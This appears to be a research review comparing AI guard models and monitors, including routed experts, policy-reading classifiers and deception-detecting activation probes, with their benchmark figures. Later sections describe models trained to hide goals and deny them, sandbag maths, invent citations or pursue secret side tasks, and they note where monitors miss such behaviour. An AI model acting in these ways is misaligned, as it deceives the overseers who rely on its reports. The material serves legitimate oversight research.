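For comparison, Mo and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary guard models on the same training data, each covering all 15 categories. The table shows results on test conversations from the same sources as the training data. It leaves out the other model families and gives the combined parameter count of the router and the five experts. Macro and micro F1, computed only on harmful conversations, measure how well a system names the categories. Unsafe F1 measures the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

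| System | Total parameters | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | Unsafe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 62.65 | 69.83 | 89.81 |
| RouteGuard, 0.6 billion router | 3.6 billion | 67.76 | 70.58 | 88.67 |
| General, 4 billion | 4 billion | 69.93 | 71.27 | 91.38 |
| RouteGuard, 4 billion router | 7 billion | 70.24 | 71.88 | 91.45 |
| General, 8 billion | 8 billion | 70.54 | 71.84 | 91.26 |
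| RouteGuard, 8 billion router | 11 billion | 70.99 | 72.21 | 91.48 |

At the largest size, RouteGuard leads by 0.45 points of macro F1. A seven-point change in F1 in one of the 15 categories would produce that gap, and in a category as small as child abuse, a few test cases could cause a change that large.

Macro F1 rises with total parameter count in every row, whatever the design, so it is hard to credit specialisation with any of the gain on familiar data. A fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, also beat the smallest RouteGuard (69.37 against 67.76).

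Training on GuardZoo's own categories affected performance far more than the choice between one model and several. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's macro F1 rose from 26.63 to 70.54 with fine-tuning. Part of that increase came from learning a new set of labels, so the low initial score doesn't mean the original was a bad detector.

Mo and colleagues also kept two of the nine sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, out of training and tested the systems on the 6,663 conversations in them.

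| System | Accuracy | Unsafe F1 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 83.13 | 46.43 | 20.55 | 34.59 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 81.45 | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 83.88 | 65.64 | 24.52 | 44.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 84.77 | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard, 4 billion router | 86.76 | 66.05 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard, 8 billion router | 87.09 | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

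All the systems did much worse at naming categories. RouteGuard's best macro F1 is 31.01, two points above Llama Guard 3, and it leads by nearly seven points on micro F1. These results are better evidence for the design than the first table, because Llama Guard 3 is about as large as the smaller RouteGuard and still scores lower.

Llama Guard 3 and the larger RouteGuard have almost the same unsafe F1, but they make different errors. Their accuracy and F1 figures together imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 990 violations and RouteGuard about 850, while Llama Guard 3 raised about 300 more false alarms. An operator who cares mostly about missed violations might well prefer Llama Guard 3, even though it is worse at identifying the kind of harm.

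RouteGuard caught far more violations than the general Qwen3Guard of the same size as its router. By the same arithmetic, the general model, with 8 billion parameters, caught only about 360. RouteGuard can't flag a conversation unless its router does, so the router, also a Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, must have recognised at least 850 on its own. The experts therefore can't explain the extra detections. Perhaps choosing among five broad domains carries over to new sources better than choosing among 15 narrow categories, or perhaps the general model's training run went badly.

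### Which domains gained from an expert

Mo and colleagues compared experts and general models within each domain as well. The table gives macro F1 over the categories in that domain.

| Domain | Categories | Expert, 0.6 billion | General, 0.6 billion | General, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 1 | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 5 | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
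| Non-violent misconduct | 1 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 4 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The agent safety expert beat a general model more than ten times its size by 11 points. Agent logs differ from chats both in how they look and in the rules for judging them. An agent that deletes emails without permission has acted unsafely, but a detector of harmful content would not flag the text.

The expert for non-violent misconduct also covers a single category, but it did slightly worse than a general model of the same size. So a narrow task isn't enough to give a specialist an advantage. Non-violent misconduct overlaps with many other categories, as the smart-lock case shows, and a model that has also learned about those categories may be better at telling them apart.

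On social risks, which include hate speech, misinformation and sexual content, the small expert beat the small general model, but at larger sizes the general model did better. With 8 billion parameters each, the general model scored 74.2 and the expert 71.8. Separate training seems to have hurt the larger experts here, which would fit evidence from other fields that training on related tasks together can improve performance.

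These scores come from easier test cases than the overall results. The large general model's scores in the table average about 78 when weighted by the number of categories, yet its overall macro F1 is 70.5. The average would still be 73 if the model scored zero on the fifteenth category, which the table omits. Mo and colleagues may have tested each domain only on conversations that belong to it. If so, the gaps in the table show an expert's advantage after perfect routing, and a deployed system would gain less.

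### Extra parameters, router misses and missing experts

RouteGuard has three billion more parameters than its router alone, so Mo and colleagues built a control of the same size as RouteGuard. The control also has five small experts and a router, but each expert covers all 15 categories, and the experts differ only in their random training seed. To train the control's router to pick two experts, for example, they tried all ten pairs on each training conversation and chose the pair whose combined answer was closest to the correct labels.

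With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, the control with two experts had a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. Five general models and a way to choose among them therefore did as well as five specialists, so extra capacity could account for all of the small RouteGuard's five-point gain. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard's macro F1 rose to 70.24, while the control's hardly changed.

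Mo and colleagues conclude that a better router helps only when the experts differ meaningfully. That's probably true, but the two routers also have very different tasks. RouteGuard's router learns to recognise kinds of harm, and a larger model is better at that. The control's router has to predict which random seed produced the better answer, which may be nearly impossible at any size. A fairer control would let all five general experts vote, with no router. A single general model with 4 billion parameters also scored 69.93, so the larger router could have performed nearly as well without the experts.

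With the same five experts, changing the router moved the macro F1 score by up to 22 points, about fifty times RouteGuard's lead over the best general model. A router that copied the domains of the most similar training conversations reached 48.55, three other conventional routers reached 58 to 59, and the language-model routers reached 68 to 71.

Errors by the router and the experts also compound. If the router sends 95% of violations to the right expert and the expert recognises 95% of those, the system catches only about 90%. Running all five experts on every message would avoid router misses and take about as much compute as a single 3-billion-parameter model, but any of the five could then raise a false alarm on any message.

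A threat that fits no expert is a harder problem. GuardZoo has 15 categories, but the five experts listed in the paper's appendix cover only 14, leaving out terrorism and organised crime. This may be an error in the list. If the list is right, a conversation whose only violation is terrorism has no matching domain, so the training rule would teach the router to treat it like a safe conversation and let it through. A general model with one safe-or-unsafe output might still detect a kind of harm that nobody has assigned to it, so a cautious developer might keep one running beside the experts.

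### Guards that read a written policy

One model can also specialise by following a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, can classify spam with one policy and threats with another. An ordinary classifier is not given the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining it.

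OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few borderline examples. Early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length, although the model can handle about 10,000. Ten policies of 500 tokens each would therefore fit in one prompt, but that prompt would be about ten times the recommended length.

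OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. Written policies are most useful when a developer has few labelled examples or expects the rules to change.

### One combined prompt or several separate ones

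If a model reads all the policies at once, its answer about one policy may depend on which others are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference, a rubric being one criterion that a judge applies. Let M(c, R)[r] be a judge's verdict on criterion r for conversation c when the prompt contains the set of criteria R. An ideal judge would satisfy

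M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two sets R and R′ that both contain r. Deleting the spam policy from a prompt, for instance, should never change the verdict on threats.

Human graders also let their opinion of one quality affect their score for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. Someone who likes an essay's style, for example, tends to mark its argument more generously. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its language-model judges one criterion at a time to avoid this effect. It uses prompts with the whole rubric mainly for comparison with another type of model.

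Developers of guard models have seen the problem too. OpenAI found that adding policies to one prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for text and images, reports that checking content against each block of rules separately was more reliable than using one joint prompt. Both findings point the same way, but neither source reports the size of the difference, so we can't tell from them whether ten separate calls are worth the money.

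OpenAI published one measure of accuracy for prompts that combine several policies. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, where a text counts as correct only if the verdict on every policy is right. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 46% of texts entirely right. Scores this low could therefore occur even if the policies did not interfere with one another. Measuring interference requires running the same policies one at a time on the same texts and comparing the answers.

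Prompt length can determine whether a single call covers every property. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave open models ten example posts for each of nine harmful labels, plus safe examples, which together were too long for one prompt. It therefore split the labels into three groups (sexual, graphic and hostile content) and used a separate call for each. Other developers could try this compromise between one call for all labels and one call per label, even when all the examples would fit in one prompt.

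SingGuard keeps the rules apart within a single pass. In an ordinary prompt, a language model can use any earlier token when it processes a later one, so rule 7 can affect how it reads rule 8. SingGuard puts the content before the rules and blocks the connections between rules, so the model processes each rule using only the content and that rule's own text. It also numbers the token positions as if each rule came directly after the content. In principle, this gives the same answers as separate calls, but the model processes the content only once. With 30 rules, SingGuard's smallest version ran more than five times as fast.

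### Many labels in one pass

GLiGuard scores all labels together and generates no text. Its input is a list of tasks and their possible labels, followed by the message. Zaratiana and colleagues place a marker before each label, and the model computes a vector for each marker that reflects both the message and all the other labels. A small network then turns each vector into a score. For a task with one right answer, such as safe or unsafe, the scores become probabilities that add up to one. For kinds of harm, which can occur together, each label gets its own probability and a threshold of 0.5.

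GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 87.7 at detecting harmful requests, against 89.4 for the best of six much larger guard models. For harmful replies it averaged 82.7, second to Qwen3Guard's 84.1. It led all seven models on two of the four reply tests, but on XSTest, which includes questions that sound alarming but are harmless, it scored 74.3, against WildGuard's 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues say they still need to fix its sensitivity to harmless trigger words.

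They also tested whether the extra labels improve the overall verdict. The table compares GLiGuard's F1 on harmful requests when only the safety label can raise an alarm and when a detected kind of harm or jailbreak strategy can also raise one.

| What can raise an alarm | OpenAI moderation | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label only | 73.0 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
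| Safety or kind of harm | 69.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety, kind of harm or jailbreak | 66.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

Each added signal catches more violations on the two tests full of plainly harmful requests but raises more false alarms on the more ambiguous moderation data, so the average barely changes. For replies, adding the type of harm as a signal left the average unchanged at 82.7. More detailed labels may still be worth having because they help an operator decide how to respond to an alarm.

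GLiGuard's labels can influence one another, which SingGuard's design prevents. These experiments don't show whether that influence hurts performance, because they changed how GLiGuard combines its answers but not which labels it processed together.

### What naming the check can change

A monitor may also fail because nobody has told it what to look for. To measure this, *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) first works out the best any monitor could do with the evidence it receives.

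Xu uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations that the monitor blocks and the share of acceptable cases that it approves. Guessing gives 50%. The best possible score depends on how differently violations and acceptable cases look. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference from 0 (they look exactly alike) to 1 (they never look alike). It is the largest difference, over all sets of observations, between the probability that a violation falls in the set and the probability that an acceptable case does.

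A coin makes this concrete. Suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads 80% of the time, then shows an observer one toss. The observer's best strategy is to say "trick" after heads and "fair" after tails. That is right for 80% of the trick coin's tosses and 50% of the fair coin's, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. The probability of heads differs by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so TV is 0.3, and

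1/2 + TV/2 = 0.5 + 0.15 = 65%

No observer can do better from one toss. The limit would be 50% if both coins were fair, since TV would be 0, and 100% if one coin always landed heads and the other always tails.

The general proof is short. Let A be the set of transcripts that a monitor approves, P₀(A) the probability that an acceptable transcript falls in A, and P₁(A) the same for a violation. Then

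balanced accuracy = 1/2 × [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = 1/2 + 1/2 × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

and by definition the last bracket can't exceed TV.

In Xu's experiment, a customer asks an assistant for personal information, such as a delivery address. The assistant commits a violation if it gives another customer's value. Xu could set TV to any level. At 0, both customers' values come from the same pool of interchangeable entries and a coin toss decides which one is the customer's own, so the transcript contains no clue to which it is. At 1, the leaked value is always of the wrong type, such as the blood group "O+" for a delivery address.

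At TV = 0, the nine language models used as monitors necessarily scored about 50%. At TV = 1, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the list for that field scored 100%. Xu then gave the monitors a rule to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested with and without the rule, it raised the average at TV = 1 from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The rule made no difference at TV = 0.

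The program had the advantage of a complete list of valid values. But a model doesn't need the list to recognise that O+ isn't an address, so most of the shortfall came from the models failing to make an obvious check. The models were old and mostly modest, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and their answers were limited to 40 tokens, which left no room to reason. A current model that reasons first might make the check unprompted.

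This is good evidence that precise instructions help, but weaker evidence that separating them helps, because Xu named one check at a time. A single prompt listing ten checks might work nearly as well, or the checks might interfere with one another.

### Properties that need two runs

Some violations cannot be detected from a single transcript, whatever instructions the monitor is given. If a leaked address looks like any other address, the only way to find the leak is to run the request again with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changes too, it depended on data it should not have used. Sycophancy also cannot be identified from one transcript, because a reply that agrees with the user may be sincere. The same is true of many forms of bias, as the paired résumés showed.

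Xu varied the evidence a monitor had and tested each version with and without an explicit rule for comparing the runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, including the leaks that leave no clue.

| Evidence | No rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to guess the value from the second run. It was right only 1.2% of the time, mostly because it repeated the value it had just seen. Both the evidence and the rule were necessary, and a specialised monitor that reads one transcript would still have lacked the evidence, however good its training was. The bottom row covers six models and the other rows at least seven.

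A rule that works for one property may fail for another. On sycophancy, two runs and a comparison rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but 50% on sycophancy. GPT-4o did worse on sycophancy with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). A developer who writes a separate instruction for each property therefore has to test each one on the model that will use it.

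Narrow instructions also cause monitors to miss problems outside their scope. In another experiment, the assistant sometimes leaked data in a passing remark instead of in the field the customer had asked about. Monitors told to compare only the requested field caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field but only 1.4% of the leaks elsewhere, and they flagged 0.9% of clean sessions. Monitors told to react to any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because an assistant rarely words an answer the same way twice.

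Agreement between models settled 62% of GuardZoo's labels, but models that agree can share an error. This happened in an earlier version of Xu's test. Two leading language models certified all 40 types of personal information as free of clues, but a simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could therefore beat chance just by blocking large values. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings.

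### Comparing the costs

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, timed several kinds of guard on the same four graphics processors. Their own model, AdaGuard, has about 4 billion parameters. It takes a list of policies, gives a verdict on each one, and can decide for each whether to reason first. DynaGuard, an earlier model, also reads policies. The F1 column averages scores on five public tests and one that the researchers generated. It measures only whether a guard recognised that at least one policy had been violated.

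| Guard | Average F1 | Seconds per message | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 74.6 | 0.8 | 3 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 78.7 | 1.4 | 21 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion, no reasoning | 83.3 | 2.3 | 58 |
| DynaGuard with reasoning | 83.9 | 6.7 | 151 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion, low effort | 90.5 | 8.1 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, high effort | 82.0 | 63.0 | 1,600 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3 | 2.6 | 116 |
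| AdaGuard, reasoning when it chooses | 90.3 | 7.5 | 669 |

The policy-reading guards were more accurate here than the two with fixed categories, but slower. Extra reasoning helped very little. It made gpt-oss-safeguard's results worse and took nearly eight times as long. AdaGuard's reasoning helped mainly on the hard policies. Late in its training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, and changed a right verdict to a wrong one in about 17%.

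Checking ten policies in ten separate calls takes up to ten times as much computation as checking them in one. Running the calls at the same time can avoid a longer wait, but at low reasoning effort gpt-oss-safeguard would still write about 2,000 tokens per message across the ten calls. GLiGuard is much faster. On a single processor, it scored short messages in 26 milliseconds and messages of about 1,000 tokens in 73 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486 milliseconds.

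RouteGuard uses less computation than a single model with the same number of parameters, because only the router runs on messages sent to the null route. On traffic with few violations, the version with a 4-billion-parameter router does about as much computation as a general model of that size. However, it needs memory for 7 billion parameters, and the developer has to maintain six models.

OpenAI combines the approaches. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall first pick out relevant messages, and a larger internal model called Safety Reasoner checks those against a detailed policy. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of all computation in some launches. Such a filter can greatly reduce computation. If it passes 2% of messages and each of those goes through ten separate policy checks, the system makes an average of 0.2 calls to the larger model per message,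 a fifth of what it would take to check every message once against a combined policy. As with RouteGuard's router, though, messages that the first stage misses never reach the second.

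## One lie detector or several

A developer who builds a separate monitor for honesty may have to split it further. A model can state something it believes is false, exaggerate, leave out an important fact or answer a slightly different question. If each of these leaves its own pattern in the activations, a probe trained on one may miss the others. Two groups reached seemingly opposite conclusions in 2026. One recommends separate probes for different types of deception, and the other trained single large probes that worked in very different settings.

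Part of the disagreement is about what to detect. Deception includes true statements chosen to mislead, which are not lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they trained it to detect lies.

### Training an instruction-pair probe

The best-known method is the instruction-pair probe, which Goldowsky-Dill et al. used in 2025. It works as follows:

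1. Collect about 200 short statements, some true and some false, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Put each statement into two conversations as the model's reply. One conversation tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The model writes nothing itself.
3. Run the model on both conversations and save the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. The reply then breaks off at about "The blue whale is the", before it is clear whether the statement is true.
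4. Fit weights w and a constant b so that, for each saved list of activations h, the value p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 under the honest one.
5. To check a real reply, average the probe's scores over its tokens.

Both conversations contain the same reply, so the probe can learn only how the instruction changes the activations. The method relies on similar changes appearing when a model deceives for its own reasons. The training doesn't guarantee this, and the changes might partly reflect the model playing a role.

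### What made 2,000 probes differ

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of this recipe and trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each part explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| What varied | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
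| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to an intention to deceive and hardly at all to the subject of the lie. *Rift* (2026) reports a similar result in a very small model, where a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) worked perfectly on the other two. But all the lies in that study came from one role-play template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than deception.

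The choice of instruction pair could explain 70.6% of the variation even if one pair were better than the rest on every kind of lie, so the figure doesn't by itself show that different lies need different probes. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each part of the setup, and they tried only three of Gemma's layers.

### Matching probes to types of deception

To test whether different lies need different probes, the researchers wrote an instruction pair for each of 16 types of deception in a published taxonomy. The pair for concealment, for example, contrasts being open about the basis for a claim with hiding it. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies, five of them from the MASK benchmark. The table shows the AUROC on five of the ten datasets for the probe from the default pair and for whichever of the 16 probes did best.

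| Dataset | Default probe | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Across all ten datasets, the default probe averaged 0.689. The best single probe, which the researchers chose using separate examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

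That last figure is too high as a forecast of real performance, because the researchers picked each best-scoring probe on the same data they used to score it. Suppose all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 on a test with 27 lies and 27 honest replies, the size of the smallest dataset. Each measured value would have a standard error of about 0.07. If the errors were independent, the best of the 16 would score about 0.83. Real probes tested on the same replies make overlapping errors, and most of the datasets are larger, so the actual inflation is smaller, though never negative.

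In the first of two checks on this, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each type of deception and tested the probe designed for that type. It ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12. The effect seems real but uneven. The test is also easier than real use, because Gemma wrote the deceptive replies after being told to deceive in that particular way, with instructions much like those in the probe's training.

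In the second check, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A developer who has labelled examples of the exact situation can therefore choose a probe sensibly. The check measures rank, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in AUROC would remain.

The 16 probes also overlap a great deal. The researchers found four groups of probes that scored the same replies similarly. The probes for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, tricks, false alarms and forgery formed one group, with an average correlation of 0.85. If honesty does divide in this model, it may divide into a few parts rather than 16.

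### A truthful answer flagged as deceptive

In one MASK case, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive demands a yes or no answer on whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to address them promptly. Gemma answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly classed it as honest.

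Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe responds when a model departs from what its role calls for, so it would flag honesty from a spokesperson. It may instead respond to the spokesperson's instructions, which invite deception whether or not the model follows them. Either way, the probe would be most likely to raise false alarms when an operator most wants to know whether a model is lying.

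This case comes from the dataset with the largest improvement, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. At 0.374, the default probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so much of the improvement comes from getting the direction right. The better probe is still weak. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with the same spread, it would catch only about 6% of lies at a 1% false positive rate.

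### Training on 163,016 transcripts

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried to make a single probe more general. Working mainly at the research organisation FAR.AI, they built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in subject and format. Half the transcripts contain a lie in the final reply.

About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or false. A "yes" is true if the original answer was honest and a lie if it was false, so the probe can't identify lies from that word alone.

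The researchers compared four kinds of probe, all of which use six layers of the model:

- a set of linear probes, one for each layer, whose scores they average
- a set of small neural networks used in the same way
- a covariance probe, which measures how activations vary together across the last exchange
- an axial probe, a small transformer that compares activations across both tokens and layers.

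The researchers tested the probes in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, simulated workplaces in which an agent with software tools sometimes has secret instructions to pursue a task the user didn't request. After each step, they asked the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote the answer "No" for the agent and recorded the probe's score, then did the same with "Yes". The difference between the two scores shows how much more the denial looks like a lie than the admission does.

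The probes' best AUROC in SHADE-Arena was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes had an advantage because the agent's activations can reflect the secret instructions, which the text monitors didn't see. But a probe that detected only those instructions wouldn't do this well, because it would also flag the steps an agent took before starting the secret task. The test counted those steps as acceptable, and they made up about a third of the acceptable steps for the largest Qwen agent.

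No design was best on every agent. The table shows the share of steps that each probe flagged at a 1% false positive rate, counting all steps from the start of the secret task onward.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Small neural networks | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Axial | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Covariance | 29.1% | 64.5% |

Increasing the training data from 39,000 transcripts to about 153,000 raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and agent, though ten of the gains were 0.01 or less and three could be due to chance.

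Training on more varied transcripts made little difference. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. If each kind of lie needed its own training examples, leaving out half the families should have lowered the AUROC more. But the families don't correspond to types of deception, and many share the same follow-up format, so this is only indirect evidence that lying is a single property to detect.

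### A more specific question for long episodes

The general question about unrequested actions worked well in SHADE-Arena but caused false alarms in BashArena's longer episodes. For BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" This question raised the AUROC for the largest Qwen agent by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the probe. For Kimi K3, it raised the linear probe's AUROC by 0.12, while the axial and covariance probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 whichever question was used.

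An agent on a long job has many reasons to do things the user never mentioned, such as installing a missing package, so a denial may be technically false even if the agent did nothing wrong. The more specific question excludes most of these cases. It also describes what the testers had planted, and they chose it after comparing questions on BashArena itself, so the result is slightly inflated. The inflation should be much smaller than with 16 probes because they had only three questions to choose from.

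A developer can therefore specialise the question and keep the same probe, which requires no retraining.

### Lies about a hidden goal

False statements are harder for a lie detector to catch when nothing in the transcript contradicts them. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a particular way and deny it. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. When one of these models denies having a particular goal, it is lying if it has that goal and honest if it doesn't. The table shows how the axial probe performed without access to the models' written reasoning.

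| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Recall at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
| Favours itself when comparing assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
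| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Answers maths questions in English wrongly on purpose | 0.63 | 5% |

The first model had the hidden goal only when its instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. For free users, it behaved like the original model, so the same denial was true. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free users, which is good evidence that the probe detected more than the wording.

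For most of the other models, the probe missed at least half the lies. It was also no better than a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Both had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught about 40% of lies for a typical model.

The maths model is the clearest failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked without any context. When they put an example of its deliberate mistakes earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation could be right, but there was some signal even without the example. A language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations reached 0.80 on the same denials, though it had access to more layers and tokens than the probe.

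The probes did better than earlier ones on the seven shared models. With the models' reasoning included, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the best probe from Cooney and colleagues. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so a good part of the difference comes from using a larger probe. The reasoning revealed the hidden goal in every lie here, so the axial probe may partly have detected the goal from the reasoning.

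### Partial replications

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of 16 specialised probes on a second model. Cooney and colleagues came closest, training one probe for each of 31 open models on the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues and testing it on lies about trivia. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on the default pair. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen3.5-27B. More varied instructions evidently don't make a better general probe, but this experiment didn't match probes to types of deception.

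Cooney and colleagues also found that the default probe had an AUROC of about 0.91 on trivia lies but only 0.68 when a model followed instructions to deny knowing the user's gender. A probe that read the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?" scored at least 0.90 on the same denials. So the default probe generalizes poorly across kinds of lie, and asking a follow-up question can partly fix this. But the follow-up probe's median AUROC fell to 0.75 on models that were trained to lie rather than instructed to.

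They also found a mistake in the code that set the threshold for the original instruction-pair probe. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73%, so the recall of 95% to 99% that Goldowsky-Dill et al. published is probably too high. One of the ten datasets in the comparison of specialised probes may have unreliable labels. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check Llama's replies in that dataset, its verdicts differed from 34% of the labels for lies.

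In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three to the training data for linear probes. The mixture was not the best choice on any of the four test datasets. But the best type varied with the dataset and the layer, and on one dataset the probe did best with none of them added. When a model denied knowing something dangerous, probes trained on fabrications had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19, meaning they usually scored a lie as less deceptive than an honest reply. This supports the view that a small probe can't detect all kinds of lies equally well, though the study was small and included no significance tests.

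*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) examines whether probes trained on instructed deception also detect spontaneous deception, and whether fabrication and omission need different probes.

### Why both conclusions can be right

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with a few thousand weights on about 200 statements and tested them mostly on a model with 9 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues used up to 153,000 transcripts, probes with millions of parameters and models with hundreds of billions. A linear probe can separate lies from honest replies along only one direction, while a larger probe can learn several patterns and flag any of them. A larger probe's success therefore doesn't show that deception is one thing inside the model.

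The studies also have different targets. FIBS counts a reply as a violation only if it contains a statement the model believes is false, so it leaves out misleading truths. At least four of the 16 types in the other study (evasion, concealment, tricks and partial truths) can work without any false statement. A spokesperson who answers a question about safety by listing awards has deceived the listener but might not set off a probe trained on FIBS.

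Follow-up questions about what an agent did may narrow this gap. A false "no" is the same kind of lie whatever the agent did, so the probe has less variety to handle. Asking "Did you leave out anything the user would want to know?" might also turn an omission into this kind of lie, but FIBS wasn't designed to test this.

### How to decide between them

To compare general and specialised probes fairly, researchers would label each transcript in a large dataset by type of deception, including misleading truths. They would train one general probe on all the transcripts and a specialised probe for each type, all with the same design. To separate the benefit of specialising from the benefit of extra examples, they would train each specialised probe on as many examples of its type as the general probe was trained on. They would choose the specialised probe for each test based on a written description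 of the situation, before seeing any results, and test on scenarios unlike those in the training data.

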